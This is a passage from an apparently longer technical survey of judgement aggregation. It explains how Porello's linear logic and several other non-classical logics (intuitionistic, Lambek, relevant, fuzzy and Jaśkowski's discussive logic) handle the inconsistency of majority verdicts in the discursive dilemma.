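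Majority verdicts therefore meet a stricter standard than the theorem's, because no two propositions in them contradict each other in classical logic. The proof needs only the fact that any two majorities overlap, not linear logic. The theorem guarantees nothing further about which verdicts a majority can reach.

The additive standard does rule out some voting rules, however. Porello considers a rule under which a group of three accepts a proposition if at most one member does. Suppose one member rejects both p and "p and q", another accepts both, and the third accepts only p. The group then accepts ¬p and p & q, which have one supporter each. These contradict each other in additive logic, because p & q ⊢ p. The rule of accepting whatever at least one member accepts also fails, since it can lead a group to accept both p and ¬p. Every rule with a quota above one half meets the standard. But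 the stricter standard of having no classically contradictory pair would give the same results for these rules.

Linear logic does add an account of the reasoning. Knowing that a verdict contains no contradictory pair does not settle what the group may infer from it. Additive linear logic gives rules for these inferences, and the comparison with weakening shows exactly which step turns the members' consistent views into a collective contradiction. Porello did not design the logic to fit majority voting. According to Heijltjes and colleagues, it represents communication between two parties, one of whom sends a choice that the other receives.

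However, these rules permit very few inferences. In List's example of the budget deficit, majorities accept p and "if p then q" but reject q. The translated verdict, {p, ¬p ⊕ q, ¬q}, is consistent in additive logic because modus ponens no longer applies to the propositions that majorities accept, so the government may not infer q from p and the conditional.

In Condorcet's circle, let p be "x is better than y", q "y is better than z" and r "x is better than z", so that the majority in the earlier example accepts p, q and ¬r. Porello writes the transitivity of preferences in two ways. The multiplicative version, p ⊗ q ⊢ r, lets the group combine its two majorities and infer r, which contradicts the vote. The additive version, p & q ⊢ r, applies only if a single majority accepts both p and q, so it produces no contradiction. Porello calls the additive version "a narrower account of collective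 rationality". The group is consistent by this weaker standard, but it still ranks the options in a circle, so its consistency does not help it elect one of the three.

### Reasoning from the verdict in full linear logic

Porello answers the charge of weakness by arguing that the group, once it has translated its verdict, can "safely reason" from it in full linear logic, which includes the multiplicative connectives as well as the additive ones. In the standard profile, the court can infer p ⊗ q from its verdicts on p and q, and this conclusion is compatible with ¬(p & q). The court thus acknowledges that each proposition has majority support and that no single majority supports both.

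This claim of safety is correct. Porello only sketches the proof, but the details follow from a property called *cut elimination*. Every sequent provable in linear logic has a proof without the cut rule, and all the formulas in such a proof are parts of formulas in the final sequent. Suppose one could derive a contradiction from the translated verdict, using each proposition as often as one liked. The final sequent would contain only additive formulas, so its cut-free proof could use only the rules of additive logic. The sequent would then have exactly two formulas, and the consistency theorem rules out such a proof. Drawing intermediate conclusions such as p ⊗ q makes no difference, because the cut rule could join their proofs into a single proof from the verdict.

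The same argument shows that the court gains little from using full linear logic. Suppose a conclusion derived from the verdict contains only the connectives ¬, & and ⊕, as every translated proposition on the agenda does. The sequent again has exactly two formulas, so the conclusion follows from a single accepted proposition, and a majority of the judges must already accept it. The court therefore cannot use full linear logic to settle any question on the agenda that the vote left open. The new conclusions, such as p ⊗ q, contain multiplicative connectives, and the court needs a further rule to decide anything from them.

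The contract case provides such a rule. The defendant is liable (r) if a valid contract forbade the act (p) and the defendant did it (q). Linear logic has its own conditional, φ ⊸ ψ, which yields ψ when combined with one copy of φ. Porello uses this conditional to write the legal rule in two ways.

| Legal rule | When the court can infer liability | Result in the standard profile |
|---|---|---|
| p & q ⊸ r | a single majority accepts both p and q | no inference to r |
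| p ⊗ q ⊸ r | p and q each have a majority | the defendant is liable |

With the additive rule, the court reaches the same result as under the conclusion-based procedure. It cannot infer liability from its findings on p and q, and if it votes on r, the majority's ¬r stands. With the multiplicative rule, it reaches the same result as under the premise-based procedure. It accepts p, q and ¬(p & q), infers p ⊗ q, and finds the defendant liable. Unlike the ordinary premise-based procedure, the multiplicative rule does not require the court to overrule the majority's rejection of "p and q".

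The multiplicative rule can bring the contradiction back. If the judges also vote on liability, a majority accepts ¬r, which contradicts p, q and p ⊗ q ⊸ r even in linear logic. Porello avoids this by treating such rules as *collective constraints*, which the group uses to reason from its verdicts but individual judges do not apply. The court votes on the premises and the constraint, then deduces r without a vote. This keeps its judgements consistent, but two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable and have no opportunity to say so.

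For collective constraints in general, Porello guarantees consistency only if the translated agenda and the constraints together have the median property, which majority rule also requires in classical logic. The theorem removes this condition for groups that only vote, but not for groups that adopt multiplicative rules for acting on their votes.

Linear logic makes the court's choice explicit. In classical logic the two versions of the legal rule are equivalent, so a court that accepts one must accept the other. In linear logic they are different rules, and the court can ask whether the law requires a single majority that accepts both premises or a majority for each. This is the old choice between voting on the conclusion and voting on the reasons, and the court cannot settle it using linear logic alone.

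The operator M can express the same distinction in classical logic. The additive version corresponds to a rule that makes the defendant liable if M(p ∧ q), and the multiplicative version to a rule that makes the defendant liable if Mp ∧ Mq. The verdict Mp describes how the judges voted, whereas in Porello's logic the verdict p is a view that the court itself holds and can use as a premise.

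## Logics of majority belief, action and obligation

In linear logic, p & q stands for a conclusion that the members of one majority drew themselves, and p ⊗ q for one that only the group drew. But these formulas do not show which judges support them, or whether they describe what a court believes, what it does or what it has a duty to do. In *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, Porello adds both kinds of information.

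The example is Porello's three-judge version of *Arizona v. Fulminante*. Let p be "the confession was coerced", q "the confession affected the outcome of the trial", and r "there is a new trial". The judges' opinions form the standard profile, and all three agree that the law requires a new trial if p and q are both true. Judge 1 therefore thinks the court must order a new trial, and judges 2 and 3 think it must not.

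### Voting first, deducing afterwards

Porello's *two-step procedure* generalises the earlier treatment of the contract case. It starts from three lists:

- the agenda, which the judges assess in classical logic as usual
- the collective constraints, such as p ⊗ q ⊸ r, which only the group applies
- the possible conclusions, on which nobody votes.

In the first step, the group votes by majority on the agenda and on the constraints, and translates the accepted propositions into additive formulas. In the second step, it adds every listed conclusion that it can derive in full linear logic from these formulas and the accepted constraints. The group must be free to choose which premises it uses, because otherwise an irrelevant verdict would block every inference.

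In the new-trial case, the agenda contains p, q, p ∧ q and their negations, and the possible conclusions are p ⊗ q, r and ¬r. As in the contract case, the court can infer r with the constraint p ⊗ q ⊸ r but not with p & q ⊸ r.

Porello calls the result of the additive constraint the conclusion-based outcome, but the procedure yields neither r nor ¬r, whereas a majority of the judges concluded ¬r. The constraint only makes the two findings together sufficient for a new trial, so a court that lacks them could still order one for another reason. To reach ¬r, the judges have to vote on r or adopt a second constraint.

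| Constraints | Conclusions the court derives |
|---|---|
| p ⊗ q ⊸ r | p ⊗ q and r |
| p & q ⊸ r | p ⊗ q |
| p & q ⊸ r and ¬(p & q) ⊸ ¬r | p ⊗ q and ¬r |

The judges vote on the constraints, so the procedure can include the separate vote on method that Kornhauser and Sager recommended. Judges vote for the first constraint in the table if they want the court to reason from its findings, or for the second if they want a single majority to support the whole argument.

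However, constraints can make the result inconsistent. Consistency is again guaranteed if the translated agenda and the constraints together have the median property, and if each judge's constraints are compatible with that judge's own translated judgements. This is because any two accepted formulas that contradicted each other would share a supporter, which the second condition rules out.

The new-trial case passes the test as long as nobody votes on r. If r and ¬r are on the agenda, the set {p, q, p ⊗ q ⊸ r, ¬r} is minimally inconsistent and has four members.

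The test is stricter than necessary when everyone accepts the constraints. Suppose the constraint is p ⊸ r and the judges vote on p and r. The agenda fails the test because the set {p, p ⊸ r, ¬r} has three members. But if one majority accepted p and another accepted ¬r, some judge would be inconsistent, accepting both along with the constraint. Unanimous support for the constraint therefore keeps the majority result consistent.

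### Operators for three attitudes

The verdicts so far are bare propositions. Porello adds three operators, each with a subscript for the person or coalition that has the attitude:

- Bᵢ φ means that i believes φ
- Eᵢ φ means that i brings it about that φ
- Oᵢ φ means that i has an obligation to see to it that φ.

Each judge's set contains only that judge's own attitudes. If a majority shares an attitude, the group's set contains the same formula with all its supporters in the subscript. In the standard profile, judge 1 accepts B₁ p and judge 2 accepts B₂ p, so the group's set contains B₁₂ p. It also contains B₁₃ q and B₂₃ ¬(p ∧ q). These subscripts identify the majority, whereas the earlier operator M recorded only that some majority accepted a proposition.

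All three operators obey a rule of equivalents. If φ and ψ provably imply each other, then Bᵢ φ implies Bᵢ ψ, and likewise for E and O. An attitude therefore depends on a proposition's meaning, not its wording. The operators also share two axioms for combining attitudes, described in the next subsection, but their other axioms differ.

Belief has three, where ⊥ is a formula that implies everything:

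- ¬Bᵢ ⊥. Nobody believes an outright absurdity. Porello regards this as a minimum of rationality.
- Bᵢ φ ⊸ Bᵢ Bᵢ φ. Whoever believes φ also believes that they believe it. In a group, this reflects the public nature of the belief.
- Bᵢ (φ & ψ) ⊸ Bᵢ φ. Whoever believes an additive conjunction believes each part of it.

Porello allows people to believe logical truths but does not require it. Under the axioms, however, a coalition believes everything that follows from any one of its beliefs. If φ implies ψ, then φ is equivalent to φ & ψ, so by the rule of equivalents and the last axiom, anyone who believes φ also believes ψ.

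The operator E comes from logics of "bringing it about". According to Porello and Troquard, whose *A Resource-Sensitive Logic of Agency* (2014) gave a version based on linear logic, Kanger's influence led to these logics, and researchers have applied them to parliamentary powers, legal reasoning and social influence. The notion of action is very thin. It requires no intention or goal, so it suits majorities whose members want different things. It has one axiom of its own and one rule:

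- Eᵢ φ ⊸ φ. What someone brings about is actually the case.
- If φ is a logical truth, then ¬Eᵢ φ. A logical truth holds whatever anyone does, so nobody can bring it about.

In classical logic, a single axiom can replace the rule because all logical truths are equivalent. Since they are not all equivalent in linear logic, the rule has to cover each one. The rule is also why E has no counterpart to the last axiom for belief. With such an axiom, people would bring about everything that follows from what they do, including logical truths.

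For obligation, Porello adds an operator P for permission:

- ¬Oᵢ ⊥. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
- ¬Oᵢ φ ⊸ Pᵢ ¬φ. If someone has no duty to see to φ, they may see to ¬φ.
- ¬Pᵢ φ ⊸ Oᵢ ¬φ. If someone may not see to φ, they have a duty to see to ¬φ.
- Oᵢ φ ⊸ Pᵢ φ. Whatever is a duty is also permissible.

Porello offers these axioms as an illustration and not as a full theory of duty.

### Combining the attitudes of two coalitions

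In the classical versions of these logics, if one coalition believes φ and another believes ψ, their union believes "φ and ψ". This makes sense for people who pool what they know. If one witness knows that a thief was tall and another knows that the thief was left-handed, together they know that the thief was both. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* describes a standard operator of this kind, *distributed belief*, in which the group considers a world possible only if every member does.

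Pooling fails when people disagree. In the standard profile, judge 1 considers only worlds where p and q are both true, judge 2 only worlds where p alone is true, and judge 3 only worlds where q alone is true. The three judges have no world in common, so the court would have a distributed belief in every proposition. Logicians still study groups that pool their information. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025), for example, defines group belief in terms of the group's evidence and gives a complete and decidable logic for it. But a court votes because its judges disagree, so it needs a different way to combine their judgements.

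Porello replaces the classical axiom with two. The additive axiom concerns a single coalition:

Bᵢ φ & Bᵢ ψ ⊸ Bᵢ (φ & ψ).

The multiplicative axiom concerns two coalitions, which may be different:

Bᵢ φ ⊗ Bⱼ ψ ⊸ Bᵢ₊ⱼ (φ ⊗ ψ).

E and O have the same pair of axioms. The plus sign in the subscript stands for the *disjoint union* of the two coalitions, usually written ⊔. If the coalitions have no member in common, this is their ordinary union. If they overlap, each member carries a label for their coalition, so anyone who belongs to both counts twice. For example, the ordinary union of {1,2} and {1,3} is {1,2,3}, but their disjoint union has four members: judges 1 and 2 from the first coalition, and judges 1 and 3 from the second.

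Porello uses the disjoint union to keep track of what each member contributed. With the ordinary union, the court would infer B₁₂₃ (p ⊗ q) from B₁₂ p and B₁₃ q. The subscript would be the same as if all three judges had voted together, so it would not show that judge 1 belonged to both majorities. With the disjoint union, the court infers B₁₂₊₁₃ (p ⊗ q). Any two majorities overlap, so under majority rule the disjoint union always distinguishes a combined coalition from one that voted as a single bloc.

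The additive axiom does not let the court combine two separate verdicts, even when the same judges support both. Suppose judges 1 and 2 both accept p and both accept q. Without weakening, the separate premises B₁₂ p and B₁₂ q yield B₁₂ p ⊗ B₁₂ q but not B₁₂ p & B₁₂ q, which the axiom requires. The court can accept B₁₂ (p & q) only because the judges also voted on "p and q". This fits Porello's reading of additive formulas as a record of reasoning the members did themselves.

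Porello also leaves out the principle that a coalition's attitudes extend to any larger coalition that includes it. These logics start from a vote that has already taken place, in which exactly one set of people supported each accepted proposition. If judges 1 and 2 voted for p and judge 3 voted against it, B₁₂ p should not imply B₁₂₃ p. The principle is plausible for questions about power, since a larger coalition can often achieve whatever a smaller one can.

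### The court's beliefs and duties

With the classical axiom of combination, the court's beliefs lead to a contradiction in a few steps:

1. B₁₂ p, B₁₃ q and B₂₃ ¬(p ∧ q) (the verdict)
2. B₁₂₃ (p ∧ q) (from the first two beliefs)
3. B₁₂₃ ((p ∧ q) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q)) (from line 2 and the third belief)
4. B₁₂₃ ⊥ (by the rule of equivalents)

The last line contradicts the axiom that nobody believes ⊥.

In linear logic, the third belief becomes B₂₃ ¬(p & q). From the first two beliefs, the court can infer B₁₂₊₁₃ (p ⊗ q) but not a belief in p & q. Adding the third gives a belief in (p ⊗ q) ⊗ ¬(p & q). Because p ⊗ q and ¬(p & q) are compatible, this formula is not equivalent to ⊥, so the rule of equivalents does not lead to B ⊥.

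The court's beliefs would be consistent even without the disjoint union, which Porello calls crucial for a consistent model. The two conjunctions prevent the contradiction, and the subscripts show who supported each proposition. Deleting B and its subscripts from every formula turns the axioms for belief into theorems of linear logic. Both combination axioms, for instance, become statements that a formula implies itself. Any derivation of ⊥ from the court's beliefs would therefore become a derivation of ⊥ from p, q and ¬(p & q), which is impossible in linear logic.

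The full case also involves duties and actions. Each judge accepts the rule Bᵢ (p ∧ q) → Oᵢ Eᵢ r, which means that whoever believes p and q has a duty to bring about a new trial. Judges 2 and 3 also accept that they have a duty to bring about ¬r. The court's verdict therefore contains two further formulas:

- B₁₂₃ (p ∧ q) → O₁₂₃ E₁₂₃ r
- O₂₃ E₂₃ ¬r

In the classical version, the court has already derived B₁₂₃ (p ∧ q), so by the first formula it has a duty to bring about r. Combining this with the second formula gives

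O₁₂₃ (E₁₂₃ r ∧ E₂₃ ¬r).

If someone brings something about, it is true, so the formula in brackets implies r ∧ ¬r and is therefore equivalent to ⊥. The court would then have a duty to do the impossible, which the first axiom for obligation rules out.

In linear logic, the legal rule applies to a belief in p & q, but the court has only a combined belief in p ⊗ q, so it cannot derive a duty to order a new trial, and O₂₃ E₂₃ ¬r stands.

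To get the opposite result, the judges leave r and the legal rule off the agenda and adopt the rule as a collective constraint:

Bᵢ₊ⱼ (p ⊗ q) ⊸ Oᵢ₊ⱼ Eᵢ₊ⱼ r.

Porello includes one copy of this constraint for every pair of winning coalitions. The copy for {1,2} and {1,3} applies to the court's combined belief and yields O₁₂₊₁₃ E₁₂₊₁₃ r, so the court must order a new trial.

The additive rule also needs several copies. When all three judges vote for it as part of the agenda, its subscript lists all three, so it would not apply to a belief that only judges 1 and 2 held. As a constraint, it has one copy for each of the four winning coalitions in a court of three.

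The subscripts work less well for duties than for beliefs, because the formulas use the same subscript for the people who voted for a duty and the people who have it, and these can differ. In the first outcome, only judges 2 and 3 have the duty not to order a new trial. In the second, the duty to order one belongs to a coalition that counts judge 1 twice and includes judges 2 and 3, who both deny that the duty exists. A court's duties normally bind the court as a body, whoever was in the majority.

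### What Porello proves and leaves open

The central theorem extends the earlier consistency result. For every agenda and profile, the translated verdict is complete and consistent in the additive part of each of the three logics, meaning the part without the axiom for combining two coalitions. The earlier proof still works, since none of the remaining axioms and rules can add a third formula to an additive derivation, but it must now handle the fact that two contradictory formulas may have different coalitions in their subscripts. Replacing both coalitions with a judge who belongs to both turns the formulas into attitudes that the judge holds. The formulas still contradict each other, because any axiom that applies to two different coalitions also applies when they are the same. The judge would then be inconsistent, contrary to assumption.

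Porello adds, without giving a detailed proof, that the group can also reason safely from its verdict in the full logics. Collective constraints are safe under the same condition as before.

The theorem depends on a very lenient test of consistency. Porello bases these logics on the intuitionistic version of linear logic, mainly because it has simpler models, and adds a *strong negation* that treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically. A set counts as inconsistent if it yields ⊥. But no axiom leads from φ and ¬φ to ⊥, and a state in one of Porello's models can support both, so even a verdict that contained p and ¬p would pass. A stricter test also counts a set as inconsistent if it yields some proposition and its negation. Majority verdicts pass this test too, because in additive logic the proposition and its negation would each follow from a single accepted proposition, and some judge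 would accept both of those propositions.

Porello also proves that the logics are sound and complete for a class of models. A model consists of states, which one can think of as bundles of information, and an operation that combines two states into one. A state supports φ & ψ if it supports both φ and ψ. It supports φ ⊗ ψ if it contains at least the combination of a state that supports φ and a state that supports ψ. As in neighbourhood semantics, each coalition has a list of sets of states at every state. The coalition believes φ at a state if the set of states that support φ is on its list there.

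Each axiom corresponds to a condition on these lists. For Eᵢ φ ⊸ φ, every set on the list at a state must contain that state. For Bᵢ (φ & ψ) ⊸ Bᵢ φ, a list that contains a set must also contain all its supersets. Porello's text reverses this last condition. As printed, it would imply that anyone who believes p also believes p & q, for any q.

The proofs cover belief and action in full, but cover obligation only without the axiom that duties are permissible. In a classical model, a condition for that axiom would refer to all the worlds where φ is not true. In these models, failing to support φ is not the same as rejecting it, so Porello would need a new device and leaves the problem for later.

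Completeness means something different here than in Pauly's theorem about majority voting. Pauly's axioms describe exactly the verdicts that a majority can produce. Porello's axioms don't specify how many people a coalition needs, and they don't connect B₁₂ p with B₁ p and B₂ p. The majority rule works outside the logic, selecting the formulas the group accepts, and the logic then describes what follows from them.

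Porello's proofs do not cover the court case. Its legal rule connects beliefs with duties, and those duties concern actions, so formalizing it requires a single logic with operators for belief, action and obligation. Porello expects that merging the three separate logics will produce this logic, and that the consistency theorem will carry over because merging adds no new axioms. But the standard theory of such mergers covers normal operators on a classical base, while Porello's operators are non-normal and have a non-classical base.

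The computational complexity of these logics is also an open question. Deciding whether a formula is provable in intuitionistic linear logic is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (Porello and Troquard, 2015) showed that provability in a logic of action for single agents is also in PSPACE. Porello argues that the coalition logics should at least be decidable, but does not prove it or determine the complexity of the merged logic.

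### Who acts, and who is responsible?

In *A Logic for Reasoning about Group Norms*, Porello returns to group action and duty, this time with classical logic as the base. The new logic connects a group directly to its members. A group brings about φ by majority if more than half its members bring about φ. Porello also allows other rules, such as higher quotas, but all the rules must satisfy systematicity, which excludes the premise-based procedure.

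In classical logic, conflicting majorities are especially troublesome when the attitudes are actions. If different majorities brought about p, q and ¬(p ∧ q), all three would be true, and a contradiction would follow without any axiom of combination. The three remedies Porello lists are to give up the principle that whatever a group brings about is the case, to exclude the inconsistent outcomes by examining the voting procedure and the conditions under which it fails, or to use linear logic or a similar system.

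However, the conflict cannot arise if the members do what the profile describes. In the standard profile, judge 1 would bring about p while judge 3 brought about ¬p, and these cannot both happen. More generally, if everything each member brings about is true, then everything a majority brings about is true too. The profile makes sense for actions only if it records what the members propose or vote for, which need not happen. The first remedy is reasonable on that reading, but "brings about" is then an inaccurate name for the operator.

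The new logic also distinguishes two views of who acts when a group decides by majority. When a parliament passes a bill, one can say that only the members who voted for it brought it about, or that the whole parliament did, including those who voted against. Porello gives an axiom for each view and leaves the choice open. A group can also act by every member doing the same thing, as when each member of a programme committee returns a review on time. But if every member of a parliament orders a pizza, it would be odd to conclude that the parliament has ordered pizza. Porello suggests distinguishing what people do as members of a group from what they do as private individuals, and leaves this for later work.

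Duties raise a further question. *Reasoning with group norms in software agent organisations* distinguishes the agents to whom a norm is addressed, those who will act on it, and those who are responsible for making sure that someone complies. Porello draws on related work and describes four ways in which a group's duty can affect its members:

- every member has the duty
- a representative has it
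- a designated part of the group has it, such as the winning coalition
- only the group as a whole has it.

The choice matters most to people who were outvoted. A member of parliament who opposed a measure still has a duty to bring it about if the whole group counts as acting and every member has the duty, but not if the duty passes only to the winning coalition. For the first three options, Porello gives axioms that derive the duties of individuals or smaller groups from the duty of the whole. The fourth has no axiom, because Porello defines it by the absence of any such transfer. Under this option, if a court as a whole has a duty to order a new trial, the logic does not determine what any particular judge has to do.

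## How other non-classical logics fare under majority rule

Additive linear logic has no minimally inconsistent sets of three or more propositions, so a majority verdict can never contain one. Most other non-classical logics do have such sets, and a majority can accept one just as it can in classical logic. Porello applies this test to a range of logics, and one short derivation decides most of the cases:

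1. p ⊢ p
2. q ⊢ q
3. p, q ⊢ p and q (from 1 and 2)
4. p, q, not (p and q) ⊢ (by negation)

The derivation does not use excluded middle, the principle that either p or ¬p holds, and it uses each premise exactly once, in the original order. In a logic without excluded middle, weakening, contraction or the freedom to reorder premises, the majority verdict in the standard profile is therefore still a contradiction. The only remedy is to block line 3, as additive linear logic does.

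### Logics that keep weakening

Adding vocabulary or principles to classical logic cannot prevent inconsistent majority judgements, because any set of judgements that was inconsistent before remains inconsistent. This applies to modal logics, which add operators such as "necessarily", and to description logics, which computer scientists use to define concepts in knowledge bases.

Intuitionistic logic is weaker than classical logic. Intuitionists accept a statement only if they have a proof of it, and they reject excluded middle because there may be no proof of either p or ¬p. The logic might suit a court that must base every finding on evidence, since failing to establish that the defendant did something does not establish that the defendant didn't. Porello therefore lets the judges leave questions open. But the standard profile still produces a contradiction, because p and q still yield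 p ∧ q, and ¬(p ∧ q) now means that p ∧ q implies the absurdity ⊥.

Porello proves that majority rule is always consistent on an intuitionistic agenda exactly when the agenda has the median property. Dietrich and List's formula for a safe quota also carries over. A theorem that Valery Glivenko published in 1929 implies that a set of propositional formulas is inconsistent in intuitionistic logic if and only if it is inconsistent in classical logic, so the change of logic makes no additional propositional agenda safe. The same sets are also inconsistent in every logic between the two, including Gödel–Dummett logic, which adds to intuitionistic logic the principle that, of any two propositions, at least one implies the other.

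Affine logic is linear logic with weakening, so the only classical rule for premises that it lacks is contraction. Dropping contraction does not block the contradiction in the standard profile, because its derivation never uses a premise twice. Since affine logic has weakening, the court can no longer avoid the contradiction by reading its third verdict as ¬(p & q).

### Premises in a fixed order

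Joachim Lambek devised the *Lambek calculus* in 1958 to analyse the grammar of sentences, where word order matters. It drops weakening, contraction and the rule that premises can change places. Its conjunction p ⊙ q means roughly "p, then q", so it differs from q ⊙ p. One of its two conditionals, φ \ ψ, yields ψ only if φ stands immediately to its left, while the other requires φ immediately to its right.

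Judgement sets become lists, in the order of the agenda. Suppose the agenda contains p, q, p ⊙ q and (p ⊙ q) \ ⊥, which denies p ⊙ q. With the votes of the standard profile, the majority accepts the list

p, q, (p ⊙ q) \ ⊥.

The first two items yield p ⊙ q, which stands immediately to the left of its denial, so the list is contradictory. If q had come first on the agenda, the majority's list would be q, p, (p ⊙ q) \ ⊥. The first two items would then yield only q ⊙ p, and the list would not be contradictory.

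Porello suggests using such logics when the order of decisions matters. For example, a council might have a rule that work begins once it has approved the plan and then the budget. If it approves the budget first, the rule does not apply. But these logics help only where the group means "p, then q". When a court asks whether two facts both hold, the order in which it established them is irrelevant.

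Porello's exact result is again that an agenda is safe if and only if it has the median property, provided that the members' lists are robustly consistent. Ordinary consistency isn't enough, as the following lists show:

- judge 1: p, p \ ⊥, r
- judge 2: p, p \ ⊥, r \ ⊥
- judge 3: p

Judges 1 and 2 each accept both p and its denial, p \ ⊥, but neither judge's full list yields ⊥, because a proof would leave the last item unused. The majority accepts p and p \ ⊥ but neither view of r, so its list does yield ⊥.

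### Contraction without weakening

Relevant logicians reject weakening because they think premises should have some bearing on the conclusion. In classical logic, "the contract is valid" implies "if the moon is made of cheese, the contract is valid". The relevant logic R blocks this inference. R can be obtained from linear logic by adding contraction and the distributive laws, which make p & (q ⊕ r) equivalent to (p & q) ⊕ (p & r).

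The relevant logic R has both additive and multiplicative conjunction. With the multiplicative one, majority rule can produce inconsistent judgements, because p, q and ¬(p ⊗ q) are jointly contradictory, as they are in linear logic. Porello proves that majority judgements stay consistent in the additive part of R. Contraction causes no inconsistency there, as in additive linear logic, because it can only remove premises, and the distributive laws only replace one formula with another.

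With contraction, p ⊗ q follows from p & q. This fits majority voting, because a majority that accepts both p and q is also a majority for each. Weakening replaces a majority for p and a majority for q with a single majority for both, which may not exist.

Contraction makes the standard of consistency slightly stricter. In additive linear logic, p & ¬p is not contradictory by itself, although two copies of it are. Contraction reduces the two copies to one, so p & ¬p is contradictory in R. Majorities still meet this standard, because no consistent member accepts p & ¬p.

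However, the guarantee depends on how one combines premises. Relevant logicians often use a looser notion of consequence, on which p and q always yield p & q. On that notion, the court in the standard profile is committed to both p & q and its negation. Porello's theorem therefore applies only if one combines premises as linear logic does.

Whether a logic is safe under majority rule also depends on its conditional. The *logic of bunched implications*, which is used in computer science, resembles R in having two kinds of conjunction and no general rule of weakening. But its additive conditional is the intuitionistic one, so modus ponens applies to it, and p, "if p then q" and ¬q are together contradictory. Each of the three can win a majority, as in List's example of the budget deficit, so the additive part of this logic is unsafe. The additive parts of linear logic and R are safe because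 their additive conditional is too weak for modus ponens.

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logics let truth come in degrees, usually from 0 to 1. The best-known ones, including Łukasiewicz logic and Gödel–Dummett logic, keep the weakening rule and therefore don't guarantee consistent majority judgements. If p and q are both completely true, then "p and q" is completely true and its negation is completely false.

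*Uninorm* logics are fuzzy logics without weakening. Adding the distributive laws and the axiom (φ ⊸ ψ) ⊕ (ψ ⊸ φ), a counterpart of the extra principle in Gödel–Dummett logic, to linear logic gives a basic uninorm logic. Porello suggests, without proof, that the additive part of such a logic should be safe under majority rule because the axiom does not add premises.

A small model shows that a contradiction among additive formulas involves at most two of them. Its values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, plus a lowest value that the argument does not need. Negation swaps 0 and 2 and leaves 1 unchanged. The connective & takes the smaller of two values, ⊕ takes the larger, and ⊗ adds them, stopping at 3. Premises can be contradictory only if their values never add up to more than 2. If every simple proposition has the value 1, every additive formula does too. Three or more premises then add up to 3 and cannot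 form a contradiction. The argument about overlapping majorities then shows that majority judgements are consistent. Contraction also holds in the model, which confirms the result for R.

A group's verdicts can also come in degrees. Suppose each judge assigns 1 to the propositions they accept and 0 to those they reject, and the court averages these values. In the standard profile, p and q get 2/3 each and "p and q" gets 1/3. These averages are coherent probabilities, since each is the chance that a judge picked at random accepts the proposition. The dilemma returns only if the court then accepts every proposition with a value above 1/2.

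In 2013 Frederik Herzberg gave an algebraic theory of such rules that covers both yes-or-no judgements and probabilities. It implies the dictatorship theorem and an older result that groups can pool probabilities by taking weighted averages. The two results are closely related because, when members' values are all 0 or 1, a weighted average is certain to be 0 or 1 only if one member has all the weight.

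GarcíaBermejo (2006), in *Aggregating judgments by the majority method*, defends majority rule with a similar comparison, between a group that is not unanimous and a person who is unsure. GarcíaBermejo argues that such a group should not have to meet the logical standards that apply to someone who is certain, and proposes weaker standards that majority rule satisfies. The comparison suits opinions, because a person can reasonably think p likely, q likely and "p and q" unlikely, but it is less helpful to a court that has to order a new trial or refuse one.

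### Jaśkowski's discussive logic

In *paraconsistent* logics, a contradiction does not entail every proposition. Mongin observes in lecture slides that the general logical framework of judgement aggregation leaves out these logics, although they are deductive logics and so belong to its subject. The oldest known paraconsistent logic is a logic of disagreement, which the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski presented in *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1948) and called *discussive*.

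Jaśkowski wanted a logic for discussions in which each participant is consistent but participants contradict one another. De Martin Polo explains in *Discussive Logic* that one should read each claim in such a discussion as if it began "in accordance with the opinion of one of the participants". If each participant again serves as a possible world, ◇φ means that somebody accepts φ. A conclusion follows from some premises if, whenever each premise has a supporter, the conclusion has one too.

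Suppose only judges 2 and 3 of the standard profile are present. Judge 2 accepts p and judge 3 accepts q, but neither accepts p ∧ q, so two accepted claims do not entail their conjunction. Judge 3 also accepts ¬p, but it does not follow that anybody accepts an unrelated claim r. The conjunction p ∧ ¬p still entails everything, because no judge could accept it.

Modus ponens also fails for the classical conditional. Judge 3 rejects p and so must accept "if p then r", which is true in classical logic whenever p is false. Judge 2 accepts p, but neither judge has to accept r. Jaśkowski therefore defined a discussive conditional, which means "if anyone holds p, then r". Judge 2 holds p, so a participant who knows this can accept the conditional only by accepting r, and modus ponens holds again.

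A year later, Jaśkowski (1949), in *On the discussive conjunction in the propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems*, added a conjunction that means "p, and somebody holds q". It follows from p and q even when different people support them, much as p ⊗ q does in Porello's logic. With this conjunction, even "p and ¬p" no longer entails everything. Mruczek-Nasieniewska, Petrukhin and Shangin (2024), in *On Paracomplete Versions of Jaśkowski's Discussive Logic*, report that this second paper was for some time much less known than the first, partly because it was translated into English much later.

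They also describe a mirror image of the logic, in which a claim counts only if every participant holds it and the conditional means "if everyone holds p, then q". They compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. The table shows the results of applying the two standards, and majority rule, to the standard profile.

| | p | ¬p | q | ¬q | p ∧ q | ¬(p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
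| Number of supporters | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Does someone accept it? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does a majority accept it? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Does everyone accept it? | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Under both majority and discussive acceptance, two claims can be accepted without their conjunction being accepted. But a proposition and its negation never both win a majority, whereas both are accepted in a discussion as soon as two people disagree about the proposition. A majority can also accept "p or q" while rejecting both p and q. This can't happen in a discussion, because if someone accepts "p or q", then someone accepts p or someone accepts q.

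Majority verdicts nevertheless meet a reasonable standard of consistency in discussive logic. For claims built with the ordinary "not", "and" and "or", a conclusion follows in this logic exactly when at least one of the premises classically entails it on its own. Otherwise, each premise could have a supporter who rejected the conclusion. Whatever follows from majority verdicts therefore already has majority support, so a proposition and its negation cannot both follow. This standard is stricter than that of additive linear logic.

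The discussive conditional also removes the contradiction from List's budget example. A third of the government accepts "if the deficit is affordable, we should spend more" but denies that the deficit is affordable. If the conditional instead means "if anyone thinks the deficit is affordable, we should spend more", these members reject it, because they oppose the spending and other members think the deficit is affordable. The majority then rejects both the conditional and the spending, which is consistent. But the government is now voting on a different question, and members who think an affordable deficit would justify the spending can no longer say so by voting for the conditional.

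### Leaving the dilemma undecided

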